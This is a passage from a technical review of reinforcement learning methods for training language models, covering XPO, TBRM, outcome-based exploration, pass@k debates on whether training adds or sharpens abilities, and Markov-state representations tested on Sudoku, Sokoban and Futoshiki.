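| Best and worst of eight responses | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO was slightly behind after the first round and ahead after the third. The last row is a model from Dong and colleagues (2024), who generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. It beat XPO on two of the three benchmarks but used four times as many responses. Xie and colleagues warn that scores on the chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead on either benchmark.

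The experiment also differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses were sampled from the current policy, which the paper warns against when β is small, and β was 0.1. The bonus had zero weight in the third round, so it could affect the final result only through the earlier rounds. The version published at ICLR 2025 does not include the experiment, even in the appendix. It calls the paper's focus "purely theoretical" and describes XPO as the first "simple" algorithm of its kind, whereas the preprint used the word "practical".

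Later comparisons by other groups also found small differences. In tests by Chen and colleagues, iterative DPO scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. On new prompts from the training distribution, with the training labeler as judge, all three were within a point of each other. XPO's and SE-POPO's answers were about 4% longer than DPO's, and Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to the bonus. Li and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model. On a Mistral model, XPO's win rate was 79.7% and DPO's was 78.4%. On Llama-3-8B, XPO's was 72.4% and DPO's was 73.1%.

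Chat prompts may be a poor test of exploration, because a model can usually improve its answers without discovering anything rare. Li and colleagues therefore also tested their bonus on hard math problems. They started with about 17,000 problems, removed those that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. The model trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% across three benchmarks, while models trained with three versions of the bonus solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. On AIME 2025, a high-school competition, DPO reached 23.2% and the bonus versions reached between 28.2% and 29.5%. These gains are larger than those on chat prompts, and they occur where the theory predicts that exploration should help. The experiment did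 not include XPO.

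## From preferences to reasoning, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Xie and his coauthors extended this theory to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems with a numerical solution. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the learner no longer has to infer it from comparisons. But the reward arrives only at the end of a response that may be thousands of tokens long, and the learner must determine which tokens affected the result.

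Two algorithms dominate this kind of training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partial response will eventually earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples several responses to each prompt. It then raises the probability of every token in the responses that score above the group's average and lowers it for tokens in the others.

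### One squared error per response

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TBRM, a method that uses neither a critic nor a group of responses to the same prompt. TBRM starts from the same equation as DPO. DPO compares two responses so that the prompt's value cancels out, but one response is enough if the reward is known and the model can estimate that value.

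TBRM gets this estimate from the logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to every possible next token. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing in the text it writes. The overall level of the logits is therefore free to carry other information. TBRM treats the logits as Q-values and computes the prompt's value, in units of β, as

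V(s₁) = log Σ exp( logit(s₁, a) ), summed over all possible first tokens a

It then minimizes the average, over responses, of

( V(s₁) − r(τ)/β + log( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) )²

The quantity in the outer parentheses is the sum of the Bellman errors of all the tokens, up to sign. It is zero for every response once the policy is optimal. In the earlier one-token example, β = 0.5 and the correct V is 0.247/0.5 = 0.494, so the quantity is 0.494 − 2 + 1.506 = 0 for the response with reward 1 and 0.494 − 0 − 0.494 = 0 for the response with reward 0. During training, an unexpectedly good response makes the quantity negative, and the update raises both V and the probability of that response. An unexpectedly bad response makes it positive, and the update lowers both.

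The responses need not come from the current policy. Yuan and colleagues proved that with n responses from any fixed policy, and exact minimization of the loss, the shortfall in KL-regularized reward is at most on the order of

√( H³ · C · d / n )

up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, d is the number of dimensions of the model's parameter space, and C is a form of concentrability. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters represents Q* exactly. It permits data from any source, but C grows when the data cover poorly what some candidate policy would do, so the familiar limits of fixed data remain.

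C compares individual states and actions instead of whole responses, which is surprising because the loss contains only the sum of the errors in a response. Errors that cancel within each response might not cancel for a policy that joins the start of one response to the end of another. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, explained why this problem is limited. If many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, the errors must cancel in every combination, which is possible only if all the beginnings carry about the same error. It follows that with fixed data, grading every step of a solution, which takes much more human labor than grading the outcome, has no large statistical advantage. The gap is at most polynomial in the number of steps.

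The argument depends on different responses passing through the same state. In ordinary text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so it can be reached in only one way. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states then amounts to covering whole responses. The theorem for TBRM still holds for language models, but its C can be as large as the concentrability of whole responses.

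Yuan and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 competition problems. The averages below cover six math benchmarks, including AIME 2024.

| Method | Responses per problem | Average, 1.5B | Average, 7B | AIME 2024, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8 | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 | 24.1 |
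| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 28.9 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 30.5 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM leads by about one point, though not on every benchmark. Its advantage in memory and speed is more substantial. With one response per problem, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5% less time, and each training step ran about three times as fast as a GRPO step with four responses.

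The experiments did not test the guarantee for data from other policies, because the current model wrote all the responses. They also included no deliberate exploration. β was only 0.002, so a correct response that the reference model writes once in a million times would incur a penalty of about 0.03. That penalty hardly limits what the model can learn, but the model still has to generate the response to learn from it.

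### Exploring when the reward comes last

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which Xie coauthored, studies a learner that collects its own data and sees only the total reward of each trial. The algorithm estimates the values and the reward of each step. In each round, it chooses estimates that predict a high total while fitting the past totals and the Bellman equation, and derives a policy from them. For every h from 1 to the trial's length H, it follows that policy for the first h steps and then a fixed policy for the rest, which helps to show where a mistake lies.

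If the total reward is at most 1, the learner comes within ε of the best policy after about C_cov·d·H³/ε² trials, where d measures the size of the function families. This is only about H times the bound for GOLF, which receives a reward at every step. But the learner must fit the values and the rewards together. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed a case in which a learner that first fits a reward model and then explores with it never recovers from an early error, because its policy collects no data that would expose it.

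With deterministic transitions, a simpler algorithm is enough. It minimizes a squared error over whole trials, much as TBRM does, but unlike TBRM it adds a bonus for a high predicted value at the start. The family of value estimates only has to contain Q*, whereas GOLF's theorem required it to be closed under the Bellman update.

Despite the theorem on fixed data, step-by-step rewards can be far more informative than their sum when coverability doesn't help. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed two-step problems whose rewards follow a simple formula with d unknown parameters. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² trials, but one that sees only their sum needs exponentially many in d, because the problem becomes as hard as finding an unknown direction in d-dimensional space when nearly every guess looks equally bad.

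The main algorithm also works with preferences. It compares each trial with one from the fixed policy and needs about as many trials as before, apart from a factor that depends on how noisy the labels are. With preferences, the learner could make its predictions look better by adding a constant to every reward, which is the flaw that Li, Oh and Li found in the theory behind two other bonuses. Chen, Jia and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the fixed policy's estimated reward from the prediction.

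### Does training add abilities or sharpen them?

Training on checkable answers clearly raises scores, but in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned what kind of improvement this is. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning raised pass@k for small k, but the original models did better for large k. This evidence suggests that training sharpened abilities the models already had but made them lose some others.

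For example, suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, tested whether deliberate exploration prevents this loss. Two of them, Foster and Krishnamurthy, are also coauthors of XPO. XPO's bonus pushes the policy away from the reference model's responses, while theirs rewards responses that differ from one another. They average the model's final-layer activations over the tokens of a response to get a vector h. For k responses to the same prompt, the bonus is

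hᵀ M⁻¹ h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_k h_kᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. If nine of ten responses share the same vector of length 1, the tenth is perpendicular to it, and λ = 0.1, the bonus is about 0.11 for each of the nine and 0.91 for the tenth.

They first tried the idea without any training. The model generated a large pool of responses, and the algorithm picked the most varied ones to check. With Qwen2.5-14B, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by about half on four benchmarks, with the largest gains on hard questions. Weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their activations contain less information about how responses differ. The method doesn't reduce computation, since the model must generate the whole pool before any responses are picked.

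When training Qwen2.5-7B, Tuyls and colleagues added the bonus to GRPO's reward. The resulting model needed about 80 attempts on AIME 2024, 46 on MATH and 19 on GSM8K to match what plain GRPO achieved in 256. With many attempts, plain GRPO fell below the original model, as Yue and colleagues had found, while the version with the bonus matched or improved on the original model's pass rates. A competing method, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers, was slightly better on AIME up to 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

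On MATH, the original model also assigned lower probability to responses from the model trained with the bonus than to those from the model trained with GRPO. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration can go beyond sharpening, but a response can be unusual for the original model without using a new ability. The clearest result is that exploration prevents a loss.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2026) raises the related puzzle of why exploration improves pass@k if training mostly reinforces reasoning that the model can already do. Part of the answer may be that the model produces some solutions only rarely. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256, and raising its frequency to one in 100 makes that chance 92%. A language model gives almost every response some probability, so whether an ability looks rare or missing depends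 on how many samples a tester draws. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) likewise argue that treating supervised training as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse.

### Changing what the model sees

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) accept that reinforcement learning today mostly sharpens abilities that language models already have, but they don't think it has to be limited to this. They point out that AlphaZero discovered new strategies in board games by playing against itself, so they attribute the "capability ceiling" to how developers set up reinforcement learning for language models, not to reinforcement learning itself.

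Yuan and Xie attribute the problem to how the state is represented. AlphaZero receives the current board, which is a Markov state because it contains everything that matters for the next move. A language model usually receives the entire history instead, so it must also learn that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A Sudoku with six blanks has 64 possible boards on the way to the solution, counting the first and last, but 1,957 sequences of correct moves lead to them. With ten blanks, there are 1,024 boards and about 9.9 million sequences.

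Their remedy is to compute the new state after every action and show the model only that state. They tested it on Sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to their targets; and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. After a short supervised warm-up, they trained the models with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-4B's attempts that succeeded.

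| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Every board and all moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

When the model was given only the current board, training also raised pass@128 where it had been low, from 28% to 81% on Sokoban and from 11% to 85% on Futoshiki. On Futoshiki puzzles harder than those in training, the model solved none within 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and 53% afterwards. This is better evidence of a new ability than a higher pass@1 would be. On Sudoku, where the model could already solve every puzzle at least once, pass@128 fell from 100% to 98%.

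Yuan and Xie support the method with a bound on the shortfall against the best policy:

H·ε_opt + H·K·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P

Here ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimization, ε_stat is the typical error in judging how good a move is, and ε_P is the chance that the computed next state is wrong. K measures how poorly the policies in training cover the best policy. For a learner that sees states, K depends on how often those policies reach the right states and make the right moves there. For a learner that sees histories, the last term disappears, but K depends on whole sequences of moves and can grow exponentially with the number of moves. The bound is useful only if errors in the computed states are rare. With ten moves, each worth at most one point of reward, a 1% chance of a wrong state adds 20 to the bound, twice the highest possible total reward.

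Both versions are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a learner with histories must do worse. They also don't explain much of the gain in the table. The first board and the moves determine every later board, so a model that sees all the boards faces as many histories as one that sees only the moves. But the model that sees the boards does far better on Sokoban and Futoshiki. Yuan and Xie attribute this part of the gain to the model no longer having to reconstruct the board.

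In 2024 Xie and his coauthors blamed a lack of exploration, while the explanation in the 2026 paper is that one attempt teaches little about the next. The two are compatible because coverability, which governs XPO's bound, depends on what counts as a state. Treating all the histories that lead to the same board as one state can lower coverability enormously.

The experiments also suggest that a good state cannot replace exploration. When Yuan and Xie cut the warm-up for a smaller model on Sudoku to about a fifth, its reward stayed at zero in all three formats. A model that never solves a puzzle has no success to learn from, however clearly the board is presented. With better guidance, though, Qwen3-4B could learn Futoshiki from moves alone. It succeeded in 54.8% of attempts after training with exact feedback on every move, and in 57.9% after supervised training on 24,000 examples instead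 of the 4,000 in the warm-up. With the current board, the same kinds of training gave 64.8% and 62.5%. The moves-only format hurts most when the model has to learn from rare rewards at the end of an attempt.

The main untested question is where the states would come from outside such puzzles. Yuan and Xie ran the reinforcement learning in the true game environment, which supplied the correct board after each move. For testing, they replaced it with a separate model that predicts the next board, trained on 91,000 to 174,000 correct examples per game. They suggest that the state could be the current code and test results in programming, or the lemmas proved so far in mathematics, but they tested neither. They also point out that a summary of the history is not necessarily enough, because two histories with the same summary may call for different next steps.

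They also prevented the models from reasoning in writing before each move. When Qwen3-4B could reason, it often wrote out future boards and solved the puzzle as a whole, which would have defeated the purpose of the comparison. But this restriction also took away the moves-only models' usual way of keeping track of a changing situation. The comparison therefore does not show how much an external state would help a model that can write out its reasoning, as the models in the TBRM experiments could.
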